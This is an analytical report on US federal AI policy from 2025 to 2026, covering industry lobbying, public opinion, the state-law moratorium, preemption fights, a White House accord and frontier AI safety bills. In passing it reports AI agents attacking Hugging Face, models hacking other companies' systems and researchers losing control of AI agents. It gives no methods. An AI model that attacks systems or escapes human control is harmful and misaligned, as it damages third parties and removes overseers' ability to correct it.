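Eight of the largest technology companies reported spending $71 million on federal lobbying in 2025, or nearly $330,000 for each day Congress was in session. These figures come from *Armies of lobbyists helped Big Tech rack up victories*, an analysis by Issue One, which campaigns against the influence of money in politics. Lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI-related work that year, including a record $37.2 million in the last quarter, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental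 Clashes Ahead*. The two totals overlap because companies spend some of their lobbying budgets on outside firms.

Frontier developers' lobbying spending started low but grew quickly. Anthropic and OpenAI both set company records in early 2026 (Axios, *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter*, 2026) and broke them in the next quarter (The Next Web, *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*). Meta still spent far more in the third quarter (Gold, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, 2026). The 2025 figures in the table come from two Axios articles, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying spending* (2025) and *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025).

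| Federal lobbying, $ million | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, January–March | 0.36 | 1.6 |
| Anthropic, April–June | 0.91 | 1.97 |
| OpenAI, January–March | 0.56 (for-profit company only) | 1.0 |
| OpenAI, April–June | 0.77 (including its nonprofit) | 1.2 |
| Meta, July–September | 5.8 | 5.9 |

Meta's total covers much more than AI, since the big technology companies also lobby on content moderation, digital taxes, trade, privacy and online safety. Frontier developers' filings are a better guide to AI lobbying, but these companies don't all want the same policies. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reports that Anthropic lobbied on AI safety standards and export limits, among other topics, in spring 2026.

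Fortune (2026) reports that Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI together employed 307 lobbyists in the first quarter of 2026. By the second quarter they had 324, according to Issue One, or about six for every ten members of Congress. Michael Beckel of Issue One told Fortune that companies want "friends in Washington who will listen".

The companies also have access to the administration without going through lobbyists. At the White House lunch on 29 September, Jensen Huang of Nvidia sat on Trump's right and Elon Musk on his left. Trump said he would consult the industry before choosing someone to oversee the accord. Some AI companies have hired people with close relationships to the administration, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, and Alphabet, Apple, Meta and Microsoft pledged money for Trump's White House ballroom. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and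 his wife gave $25 million to Trump's political action committee. People have also moved from industry into government, such as David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency at the start of Trump's second term.

This access does not prove that the companies changed any decision. A president who already wants AI to develop quickly will invite the people who build it to lunch, and donors tend to support politicians who agree with them. Lobbying can also be a response to the threat of regulation. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) notes that spending rose sharply in the third quarter of 2026, as the industry faced criticism from both parties and possible tighter rules.

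The best sign that industry pressure affected policy is that the White House shortened the early access period in the June 2026 order amid complaints of overregulation. But objections from officials who already disliked regulation could also explain the change.

Other evidence counts against a simple link between money and policy. Axios noted in July 2025 that Nvidia was winning major victories in Washington while spending less than other technology giants. The government suspended one of Anthropic's models even though the company had outspent OpenAI. In September 2026, Trump dismissed frontier developers' calls for a slowdown, which would have been unlikely if they had controlled federal policy.

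But Huang agreed with Trump, and investors such as Marc Andreessen had paid for a campaign against strict rules. The record better fits the narrower claim that policy follows the part of the industry that wants speed. Even so, money usually has a limited effect. Gilens and Page cite a study of 98 policy disputes that found only "a modest tendency" for the side with more resources to win.

### Beliefs about China and growth

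Officials may sincerely believe that losing to China would do more harm than safety rules prevent, and that the economy depends on investment in AI. If so, they would likely hold to this view when donors and allies disagree, and accept restrictions when they see a security threat themselves.

Trump's record fits both predictions fairly well. After the executives called for a slowdown, he told reporters that there would be no "second place" in the race with China. But when his administration became worried about hacking, it suspended one model and set up tests of others. It did much less about loss of human control, a risk Trump had dismissed. The suspension and tests match officials' stated fears better than the companies' requests.

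There are good reasons to doubt that fear of China explains federal policy. A politician who was doing donors a favour would also talk about China, so speeches about it prove little about motive. Trump's boast of a comfortable lead also weakens the case against taking time for safety tests. Fear of China doesn't explain resistance to rules that would take almost no time to follow, such as publishing test results. A general dislike of regulation explains this resistance better.

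Industry may also influence policy by shaping what officials sincerely believe. An official who spends most of his time with investors and chipmakers may come to share their view of what America needs. Proof that officials meant what they said therefore wouldn't rule out industry influence.

### Party coalitions and the president's friends

A president depends more on his own party's voters, activists and donors than on the average American. If this explains why policy differs from majority opinion, policy should change when the other party wins the White House, and it should reflect the concerns of the president's supporters.

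Federal AI policy changed within hours of Trump's inauguration. His first AI order singled out ideological bias, a common complaint on the American right but not one of the main worries that Americans raise in polls about AI. Most of Trump's supporters approve of his handling of AI. More generally, Enns cites research showing that the party in power can affect whose preferences policy follows.

But most Republican voters want more regulation. Their approval seems to reflect loyalty to Trump, which leaves him free to choose a policy but does not push him toward any particular one.

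Trump's ties to technology leaders might explain the direction of his policy, but their influence is hard to see in what he did. Musk, who had joined the call to slow down, spent heavily on the midterms and sat beside Trump at the lunch, but got only a voluntary agreement. Republican control also can't explain why Congress passed no AI safety law under Biden, who, like Trump, relied on an executive order and voluntary promises.

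### Agreement that there should be rules, but not on which

Eighty percent of people can want a rule even if no single rule satisfies most of them. Suppose a country has three equal groups of voters who rank the options differently:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Licences | Audits | Lawsuits |
| B | Audits | Lawsuits | Licences |
| C | Lawsuits | Licences | Audits |

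Two of the three groups prefer licences to audits, two prefer audits to lawsuits, and two prefer lawsuits to licences. Whichever option the legislature picks, two-thirds of voters would prefer one of the others. Gilens and Page note that theorists since the economist Kenneth Arrow have used results like this to show that majority rule may never settle on one policy.

If disagreement over how to regulate AI caused the gap between policy and majority opinion, polls should find strong support for regulation in general but weak support for each specific rule. Americans do disagree about who should regulate AI and about working with other countries. Their low confidence in the government also gives officials who want to do nothing a convenient argument.

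But specific rules, such as required safety tests and independent reviews, are also popular. People can disagree about which rule is best and still prefer any of them to none. In the invented country, all three groups might prefer even their third choice to an unregulated industry. Disagreement may slow the drafting of a law, but it is a weak reason for having no law.

### The many places a bill can die

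A bill usually has to get through a committee and a floor vote in both the House of Representatives and the Senate, where 41 of the 100 senators can block most bills by refusing to end debate. The two chambers then have to agree on the same text, and the president has to sign it unless two-thirds of each chamber vote to override his veto. If a bill had an 80 percent chance of getting past each of these six steps, its chance of becoming law would be about 26 percent (0.8⁶).

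The obstacles to legislation should stop popular and unpopular bills alike, including some that business wants. Gilens and Page found that even when the affluent and interest groups both strongly supported a change, it happened only about 56 percent of the time. Interest groups benefit from these obstacles more often than they suffer from them, because they oppose changes more often than they support them, and it is easier to win when blocking one vote is enough. Among the proposed changes on which any interest group took a side, most of the groups involved were opposed in 55 percent of cases and in favour in 36 percent.

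The record on AI fits this pattern. Congress has passed no safety law, but the Senate also went against parts of the industry in July 2025 by removing a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill.

Obstacles in Congress can explain why there is no AI safety statute, but not why the executive branch chose to pursue AI dominance. Trump did not need a vote in Congress to revoke Biden's executive order on AI, and he could have kept the reporting rule by doing nothing.

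### Which explanations fit best

Sincere beliefs about China and growth probably best explain why federal policy differs from majority opinion. They account for the choice Trump made in January 2025, his refusal to slow down when leading developers asked him to, and his willingness to intervene over hacking. This judgement rests more on his actions than on his statements. Internal memos could overturn it, for example by showing that officials privately expected safety rules to cause no delay.

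The second factor is AI's low salience among voters. It explains how officials could favour light rules for nearly two years with little political damage, and why they began to offer concessions when voters paid more attention, though it gave them no reason to favour light rules in the first place.

Obstacles in Congress rank third among the explanations because they explain well why there is no law but hardly explain the president's own decisions. They also make his beliefs matter more, since overriding his veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

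Party coalitions rank fourth and industry influence fifth, but their order is close to a guess. Because technology donors belong to Trump's coalition, much of the evidence supports both explanations. Industry influence probably matters more for the details of policy, such as who defines an adequate audit, than for its general direction. If officials formed their views of China mainly by listening to companies that profit from rapid AI development, industry influence should rank much higher.

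Disagreement over which safety rules to adopt is the weakest explanation for the gap between policy and majority opinion. Polls show majority support for several specific rules, and the administration has made none of them a legal requirement.

### Whether officials should follow the polls

If officials are ignoring the majority, they may be right to do so. The politician Edmund Burke told voters in Bristol in 1774 that a representative owed them his judgement as well as his effort. Officials today see classified reports on China's AI programme that survey respondents cannot. They also have to consider economic growth and military strength over decades, while poll respondents may think about the question for ten seconds.

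Gilens and Page describe a theory of democracy that supports a defence of federal AI policy that departs from majority opinion. In this theory, politicians try to predict how voters will judge a policy once they have seen its results. If safety rules caused America to lose its lead in AI to China, and China used that lead against America, voters might punish the officials who adopted the rules, even though voters had asked for them.

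The defence is strongest on questions of fact. Officials may well know better than the public how many months an outside inspection would add to a model's release, and the polls provide almost no evidence of how long a delay people would accept. Poll results that change by 10 or 20 points depending on the wording are also a poor basis for choosing between two detailed bills.

Gilens and Page reply that ordinary people collectively know their own values and interests "pretty well", and they doubt that people with better information always use it for the common good. Part of the dispute over AI is about values. An intelligence report cannot settle how much risk of a catastrophe to accept for a better chance of staying ahead of China, and the people who would bear that risk have a strong claim to be heard.

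The appeal to knowledge is also harder to make about AI, because many of the people who know most about it share the public's worry, including most of the experts Pew surveyed and the heads of leading developers. The University of Maryland's briefings also did not turn ordinary people against government-run tests.

The interests of future generations don't clearly favour speed either. They would lose far less if AI-driven growth came a few years late than if an uncontrollable AI system caused human extinction, so even a small reduction in the risk of extinction could be worth a long delay.

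Burke's argument also assumes that representatives have weighed the evidence. Trump dismissed fears of an AI takeover before his task force had commissioned its report on the control of models. Officials could make a better case for overriding the majority by publishing how long they think each proposed rule would delay American companies, how large they think the lead over China is, and how they estimated the danger of going without the rule.

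## Whether public opinion has limited federal policy

Public opinion limits a government if the government would have acted differently had people held other views. No one can observe what the federal government would have done in 2025 if the public had been relaxed about AI, so the test has to be indirect. For each decision, one can list the other pressures that favored it and ask whether they would have been enough without pressure from voters.

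Opinion can bind officials in several ways, and each leaves different traces:

| How opinion binds | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|
| It blocks a measure | The president's usual allies desert him on something voters dislike |
| It alters a measure | The new version drops the parts voters disliked most |
| It prompts a concession in advance | Officials give something up before anyone forces them to, often close to an election |
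| It replaces those who decide | New officeholders do what the old ones refused to do |

Federal preemption of state AI laws is the best test of whether public opinion has limited federal policy. The administration repeatedly asked a Republican Congress for a preemption law, but Congress never passed one.

### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed Trump's main tax and spending bill, which included a clause barring states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Republicans were using budget reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass budget measures by a simple majority. The Senate's Byrd rule keeps provisions with no real bearing on the budget out of such bills. The Senate Commerce Committee therefore rewrote the clause so that states had to comply with the ban to get money from a federal broadband programme, according to Transformer's *The moratorium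 fight continues*.

Early on 1 July 2025, senators voted 99–1 to remove the AI moratorium from Trump's tax bill. The moratorium had been the top priority for large technology companies including Microsoft and Meta, and the White House technology advisers Michael Kratsios and David Sacks had backed it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025). The vote was among the worst defeats for both the administration and the companies since January 2025.

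Senators had some idea of what voters thought. In a May poll of likely voters by Echelon Insights for Common Sense Media, which campaigns on children's use of technology, nearly three in five opposed a moratorium, as did half of Republicans. Eighty-one percent agreed that Congress should not ban states from protecting children's safety and privacy online. These figures appear in *Years of Polling Shows Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI* (2026), a compilation by Public Citizen, a consumer group that wants strict rules. The 81 percent is weak evidence, since few people would say that states should not protect children. The overall opposition is stronger evidence, but it was a modest majority on a subject most voters had probably not heard of.

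The 99–1 result overstates the Senate's opposition to the moratorium. Ted Cruz, who had championed it in the Senate, voted to remove it, and the only vote against removal came from Thom Tillis, a Republican who opposed the whole budget bill, according to Newser's *Big Bill's AI Regulatory Ban Was Shot Down 99-1*. Supporters of a clause gain nothing by voting for it once it is certain to lose.

Republicans held 53 seats, and Democrats and the independents allied with them held 47. If all 47 voted to remove the clause, only four Republicans were needed for a majority (47 + 4 = 51). An explanation of the vote has to show why at least four Republicans were willing to oppose the White House, since the rest could follow them.

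Republican dissenters had mixed reasons for opposing the moratorium. They argued that it would let deepfakes spread, endanger jobs and infringe on states' rights, according to The Markup (2025). Axios (2025) reports that some thought their own states had valuable AI laws and disliked putting popular internet grants at risk. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee worried about state laws on child safety and consumer privacy. She and Cruz agreed to cut the moratorium to five years and exempt certain laws, but the deal collapsed during the night of voting. She joined Democrats and the Republican Susan Collins in proposing to remove the clause.

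State officials had also lobbied hard. Inside Privacy lists legislators from all 50 states, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors among the opponents. Governors have reason to object when Washington proposes to cancel their states' laws, whatever their voters think of AI. Their objections may be enough to persuade senators of the same party, even without polling.

The governors and the threatened grants might have led four Republicans to defect even if 60 percent of voters had favoured the moratorium. But the House vote suggests that public attention mattered, because the clause passed there while few people had noticed it. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican from Georgia, said afterwards that she had not known it was in the bill and would have voted against it. The bill passed 215–214, so her vote could have defeated it. This fits Culpepper's account of quiet politics,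 in which business does best when the public is not paying attention.

The dissenters also talked about children, deepfakes and jobs, concerns that voters recognise. They would not have needed to mention these if they cared only about the powers of states. But politicians often choose popular arguments for positions they hold for other reasons.

Both sides explained the vote in ways that suited them. Senator Ed Markey, a Democrat who co-sponsored the amendment, said it showed that Congress "will not sell out our kids and local communities", and another opponent attributed the result to the moratorium's unpopularity (Nextgov/FCW's *Senate overwhelmingly passes amendment removing state AI moratorium* (2025)). Cruz blamed China, California's governor and left-wing groups, among others, but did not mention the Republican governors.

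Public opinion probably helped block the moratorium, mainly by making it risky to support once people had heard of it. The evidence doesn't show that public opinion would have been enough alone, or that the moratorium would have survived without it.

### The defence bill and the December order

Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that by November 2025 Republican lawmakers were again circulating language to stop states from enforcing AI laws. This time they hoped to put it in the National Defense Authorization Act, the yearly defence policy bill. Congress has passed one every year for more than six decades, and few members want to vote against a defence bill over a single clause.

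A YouGov poll that month for the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, asked about this plan and found 57 percent opposed and 19 percent in favour. Among Trump voters, 43 percent opposed it, 25 percent supported it, and about a third had no view. Preemption was unpopular even with the president's own voters, the group a Republican leader has most reason to fear, but fewer than half of them opposed it.

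Republican leaders left the clause out of the final bill. Neither chamber voted on it separately, so there is no record of who broke with their party. Public opinion is also less necessary to explain this outcome than the one in July, because a defence bill normally needs 60 votes to end debate in the Senate, and the Democrats could threaten to hold it up without any Republican help. Governors and child-safety groups had the same objections as before. Public opinion may have helped the clause's opponents, but they could probably have won without it.

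Trump then acted without Congress, signing an order on a national policy framework for AI on 11 December. A president can't cancel a state law by executive order, because that takes an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling. The order therefore told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. It told the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered too burdensome and to withhold some broadband money from states that had them. It also told White House officials to recommend a federal law overriding state laws that conflicted with the administration's policy.

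That recommendation had to exempt some state laws, including those on child safety, the subject on which voters most wanted states to keep their powers. The exemption also addressed Blackburn's July objection. Public opinion may have altered the measure, but the exemption could equally be ordinary bargaining with one senator, since anyone who needed Blackburn's vote would have offered her much the same thing.

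The order also shows the limits of blocking preemption in Congress. Voters had opposed preemption in both polls and Congress had declined to pass it twice within six months, but Trump kept the goal and turned to lawsuits, a much weaker method. The moratorium would have suspended state laws across the country at once, while in a lawsuit the administration has to persuade a judge that a particular law is invalid. Because federal judges serve for life, voters have no direct control over these cases, and the president has little once they begin.

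### What the states passed meanwhile

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, less than three months after the Senate vote. The law covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the same threshold as in the Biden order that Trump had revoked. Large developers, those with yearly revenue above $500 million, must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. All covered developers must report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and the law protects employees who warn of dangers. Large developers face fines of up to $1 million per violation.

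New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought it closer to California's law and signed it that December, about a week after Trump's order threatened such laws with lawsuits. The act requires large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 72 hours. According to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), Illinois had also enacted a frontier AI law by October 2026, and all three states' laws are built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

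These laws matter to federal policy because they impose on frontier developers some of the duties that the federal government has declined to impose. A company can't easily publish a safety framework for Californians only. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on requiring developers to adopt and publish such frameworks, even though the federal government has opposed state regulation of frontier AI. If the moratorium had passed, it would probably have suspended these duties until 2035.

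Public opinion does not explain the details of the laws well. In September 2024, Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an earlier and stricter California bill that would have required developers to be able to shut a model down and exposed them to lawsuits over catastrophic harm. Public concern, as Pew measured it, hardly changed between the veto and SB 53. The sponsor then replaced most of the liability with disclosure, along the lines suggested by experts Newsom had convened, and Anthropic endorsed the new version. Majority support for rules made some law likely to be popular, but experts and companies had more influence on which law passed.

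It is also unclear how attached Americans are to state regulation. In the Echelon poll, voters trusted the states over the federal government to regulate AI by more than three to one. Yet in Annenberg's early 2026 survey, far more people wanted the federal government to take the lead than wanted the states to. The questions differ, and voters in the Echelon poll were thinking about a Congress that proposed to ban state rules without writing any of its own. The two results are consistent if many people would prefer a good national law but want to keep state laws until they get one, as half of voters told the AI Policy Institute.

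### Preemption in 2026

Supporters of preemption began to offer federal safety rules in return. On 4 June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill called the Great American AI Act. *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations* (Mitchell, 2026) describes it as a response to the White House's call for a federal standard. The draft would have placed safety duties on large frontier developers and, for three years, overridden state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models.

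Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the draft also included a voluntary federal testing programme and a requirement to disclose mass layoffs caused by AI. States could have kept their general laws, as well as rules on how companies use AI after release, such as those for companion chatbots. But according to DLA Piper's *US Federal*, the draft could have displaced three state laws on frontier developers.

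Critics mostly liked the safety duties and attacked the preemption. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but thought its sweeping preemption made it "net-negative as written" (Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*). Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI welcomed its focus on catastrophic risk and loss of control, but objected that states had already done far more on child safety and consumer protection.

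In the week of the draft's release, Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that wants AI safeguards, launched advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan "to oppose a ban on state AI legislation", according to Roll Call (2026). Such advertising can turn a general opinion that few people vote on into a problem for one politician. The advertisements don't show that Trahan's constituents responded.

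Seven weeks later Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues, two from each party, introduced the core of the draft as the FRONTIER Act, with narrower preemption. Its federal rules would override new state laws on outside audits, incident reporting and risk disclosure for frontier models, but states would generally keep their authority over how people deploy and use AI. The Foundation for American Innovation presents the narrower preemption as the sponsors' answer to criticism of the June draft. The bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. By mid-September, none of the 11 AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

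Meanwhile, Senate negotiators were working on a stronger bill. Their September draft would have let the government block unsafe models and given AI companies a *duty of care*, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. It would also have overridden state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

| Proposal | What states would have lost | What companies would have had to accept |
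|---|---|---|
| Budget bill, May–July 2025 | Enforcement of most AI laws for 10 years | Nothing |
| Blackburn–Cruz compromise, June 2025 | Much the same for 5 years, with exemptions | Nothing |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Laws on model development for 3 years | Safety duties for large frontier developers |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | New laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosure | Federal oversight, with power to suspend a model |
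| Senate draft, September 2026 | AI laws that the federal act overrode | A duty of care, and power to block a model |
| Three bills of late 2026 | No stronger state laws | Evaluations, and power to block a model |

In 2025, supporters of preemption asked states to give up their laws and offered nothing in return. By the following summer, every serious proposal included concessions. Unpopular parts of the measure shrank and popular ones were added, as one would expect if public opinion had altered it.

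Bullock explains part of it differently. He dates a remarkable shift in the debate to April 2026, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model and the model's unprecedented hacking abilities. For months before that, he writes, administration officials had dismissed the national security risks of AI and dealt with the subject mainly by trying to preempt state safety laws. On this view, officials changed their minds because they saw what a model could do, and would have done so whatever voters thought.

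Mythos is a good explanation for the new safety duties but a weaker one for why preemption shrank, because an alarming model is at least as strong an argument for one national rule as for fifty state rules. Sponsors needed Democratic votes in the Senate, and Democrats had little reason to give up state laws that their voters liked. So public opinion probably had some influence on preemption, but it worked through party bargaining and groups that would have opposed preemption anyway.

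### Whether the September accord answered public fear

Nobody forced Trump to sign the accord of 29 September 2026, so if public opinion had any effect on it, the accord was a concession made before public pressure required one. The timing fits that explanation, since he signed it five weeks before the midterms, while the share of Americans who put AI among their top five priorities was rising quickly. House Speaker Mike Johnson, whose majority was at stake, also attended the meeting. But the description of the meeting as aimed at Americans' fears is Rugaber and colleagues' own, not a quote from an official.

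Trump's remarks on data centres are about as close as he has come to calling public opinion a constraint. He predicted that data centres would become "very popular", but suggested that if people kept opposing them, companies would have to build them overseas or in other places. He wants America to lead the world in AI, yet he was acknowledging that local opposition could move part of the industry abroad.

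He was less direct about safety. He praised the companies for "tremendous self-policing" and promised that the government would not support calls for guardrails or other restrictions. Sam Altman made the clearest reference to public feeling. His company, OpenAI, had halted the release of a new model the day before, and he told CNBC that companies had to be able to make confident safety claims "so that people don't have a bunch of anxiety".

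Trump had other reasons to act. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, and Dario Amodei had called for a slowdown. But Trump knew about both when he called the danger a hoax on 14 September, so they can't easily explain why he changed course fifteen days later. The Senate draft is a better alternative explanation. News of it also came out on 14 September, and companies facing a bill that would let the government block their models had good reason to prefer promises without penalties, as did a president who opposed legislation. If the accord was meant to prevent legislation, public opinion may still have mattered, but only indirectly, by making senators more willing to act.

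The White House published deadlines for the companies a month after the 3 November election, when it could have let the accord fade. This suggests that the accord was not purely a campaign gesture. Officials may have meant it seriously from the start, or they may have wanted something to show a Democratic Congress.

If the public had been relaxed about AI, Trump would probably not have held this meeting five weeks before an election, and he almost certainly would not have talked there about making data centres popular. The companies might have signed something similar anyway. Public concern seems to have led to a promise of outside audits. The government is still as free as before to leave developers alone, and a promise that calms people can make a binding law less likely. There is no sign yet that this promise has calmed them, since Trump's approval on AI was about the same in November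 as in October.

### Three bills after the midterms

The elections replaced many federal lawmakers. By early December, members of Congress had three serious proposals for frontier AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, which Hashim calls "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable".

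| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Senator Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) |
| Binding federal safety standards | No | Yes, through licences | Yes |
| Who tests models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
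| Permission before release | Not as a rule, but government can block | Required | Models must meet standards, and government can block |
| Distinctive feature | Least prescriptive | Full licensing | Liability, and limits on how fast capabilities grow |

The revised FRONTIER Act would bind companies least. Obernolte, who co-led the July version, has not formally joined the new one, although Trahan says they are still talking. The bill's change on state laws is a good test of whether replacing politicians matters. In July, Trahan needed a Republican partner to get a bill through a Republican House, and that version would have overridden some state laws. By December her party had won the House, and the revised bill no longer preempted stronger state laws. Opinion about preemption had probably not changed much in those months, but Trahan had less need to compromise with people who wanted it.

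Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. Hashim argues that its licensing would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. Trump's June order expressly ruled out reading its testing scheme as a licensing requirement, but the comparison makes sense if companies already feel unable to release a model over officials' objections. The MONITOR Act would make participation mandatory and give companies a legal procedure to rely on.

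The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. Evaluators would test models before companies used them internally as well as before release, in case the first harm came from a model still inside the laboratory. Developers would be liable when their models took unintended actions against third parties. The government could also limit the growth of capabilities and require a minimum of human oversight. Hashim reads these powers as allowing the government to ban fully automated AI research, in which AI systems build their successors without people. The bill goes well beyond the safety tests and audits that pollsters usually ask about, so majority support for testing doesn't establish majority support for the whole bill.

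The sponsors cite voters less often than one might expect when explaining why they want to act. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), published by her office, Rep. Sara Jacobs says that Americans are "rightly concerned", but she begins with companies writing their own rules while their models hack other companies' systems. Beyer cites recent incidents and experts' warnings. Maloy stresses outside checks and Utah's freedom to set its own safeguards. Schiff gave similar reasons in September in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026): warnings from experts and executives, researchers losing control of AI agents, and Congress's failure to regulate social media. He wrote that he had been hearing about an existential threat for years.

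Smaller bills show the same mixture. The office of George Whitesides, a California Democrat, says that a bill to monitor self-improving AI responds directly to a July statement by more than 1,300 employees of AI companies (Office of Rep. Whitesides). A bill by Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, would require a way to shut models down. Lieu's office cites the Hugging Face attack and the suspension of Anthropic's models, for which the Commerce Department had to use an export law. It also cites the 86 percent support for an off switch in the AI Policy Institute's June poll (Office of Rep. Lieu). That figure came from one of the institute's least demanding questions.

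Some of these bills would probably exist even without public concern, because incidents and expert warnings also gave lawmakers reasons to act. Voters' concern is more likely to affect how many colleagues support the bills. Moran has argued that Republicans who want to win in 2028 should answer voters' worries with safeguards that still let America move fast. Trahan has argued that Democrats can't wait until 2028 to deliver the guardrails voters are asking for. Senator Bernie Sanders told CNN that AI had become a major campaign issue and that people in the Senate were "beginning to wake up", according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). All three want action on AI and have an interest in making it sound electorally necessary. But they are telling colleagues that ignoring voters on AI has become politically dangerous, which politicians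 were not saying in 2024.

### What the new Congress can do from January 2027

Bills that have not passed expire when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so the FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts would have to be reintroduced in the next one. The SAFE AI Act was still only a discussion draft in early December. In the House, the Democratic majority could pass any of them without Republican votes. In the Senate, 41 opponents could still stop most bills from reaching a vote. If Trump vetoed a bill, an override would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member voted, and the Democrats do not have 67 senators.

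Trump's refusal in September to support guardrails suggests that he would veto a strict bill. A bill that copied the accord would be harder for him to reject, because he has already signed the accord and it leaves open turning its promises into law. Such a bill would bind companies less than the SAFE AI Act would, but it would penalize them for breaking promises they can now break without penalty.

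Democrats could also attach AI rules to the annual defence bill, as Republicans tried to do with preemption. Trump vetoed the defence bill in December 2020, partly because it did not repeal a law protecting internet companies from lawsuits, and Congress overrode him by 322–87 in the House and 81–13 in the Senate. Many Republicans who usually supported him would not hold up a defence bill over a dispute about technology companies. That precedent is encouraging for supporters of AI rules, but negotiators can also drop an unrelated clause before the bill reaches a vote, as they did with preemption in 2025.

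Congress can investigate without the president's signature. In early December, members of both parties harshly questioned Jensen Huang about Nvidia chips reaching China, and Hashim expects many more hearings and subpoenas once the Democrats take over. Committees could use the same powers to examine the accord. The six companies have promised audit reports to their own directors, and a committee could demand these reports and question the auditors in public. This would give voters and legislators evidence that the accord does not provide.

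Blocking a new preemption law is even easier, because it takes only a majority in one chamber. State laws are therefore safer from Congress than they were in 2025, though Trump's Justice Department can still challenge them in court.

Even if Congress passed a safety law, it might take effect too late to constrain President Trump much. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after enactment, so if Trump signed it in July 2027, those provisions would begin in January 2029, the month his term ends. Only the emergency power to halt a dangerous model would begin almost immediately, and his Commerce Secretary would hold it until the rest took effect.
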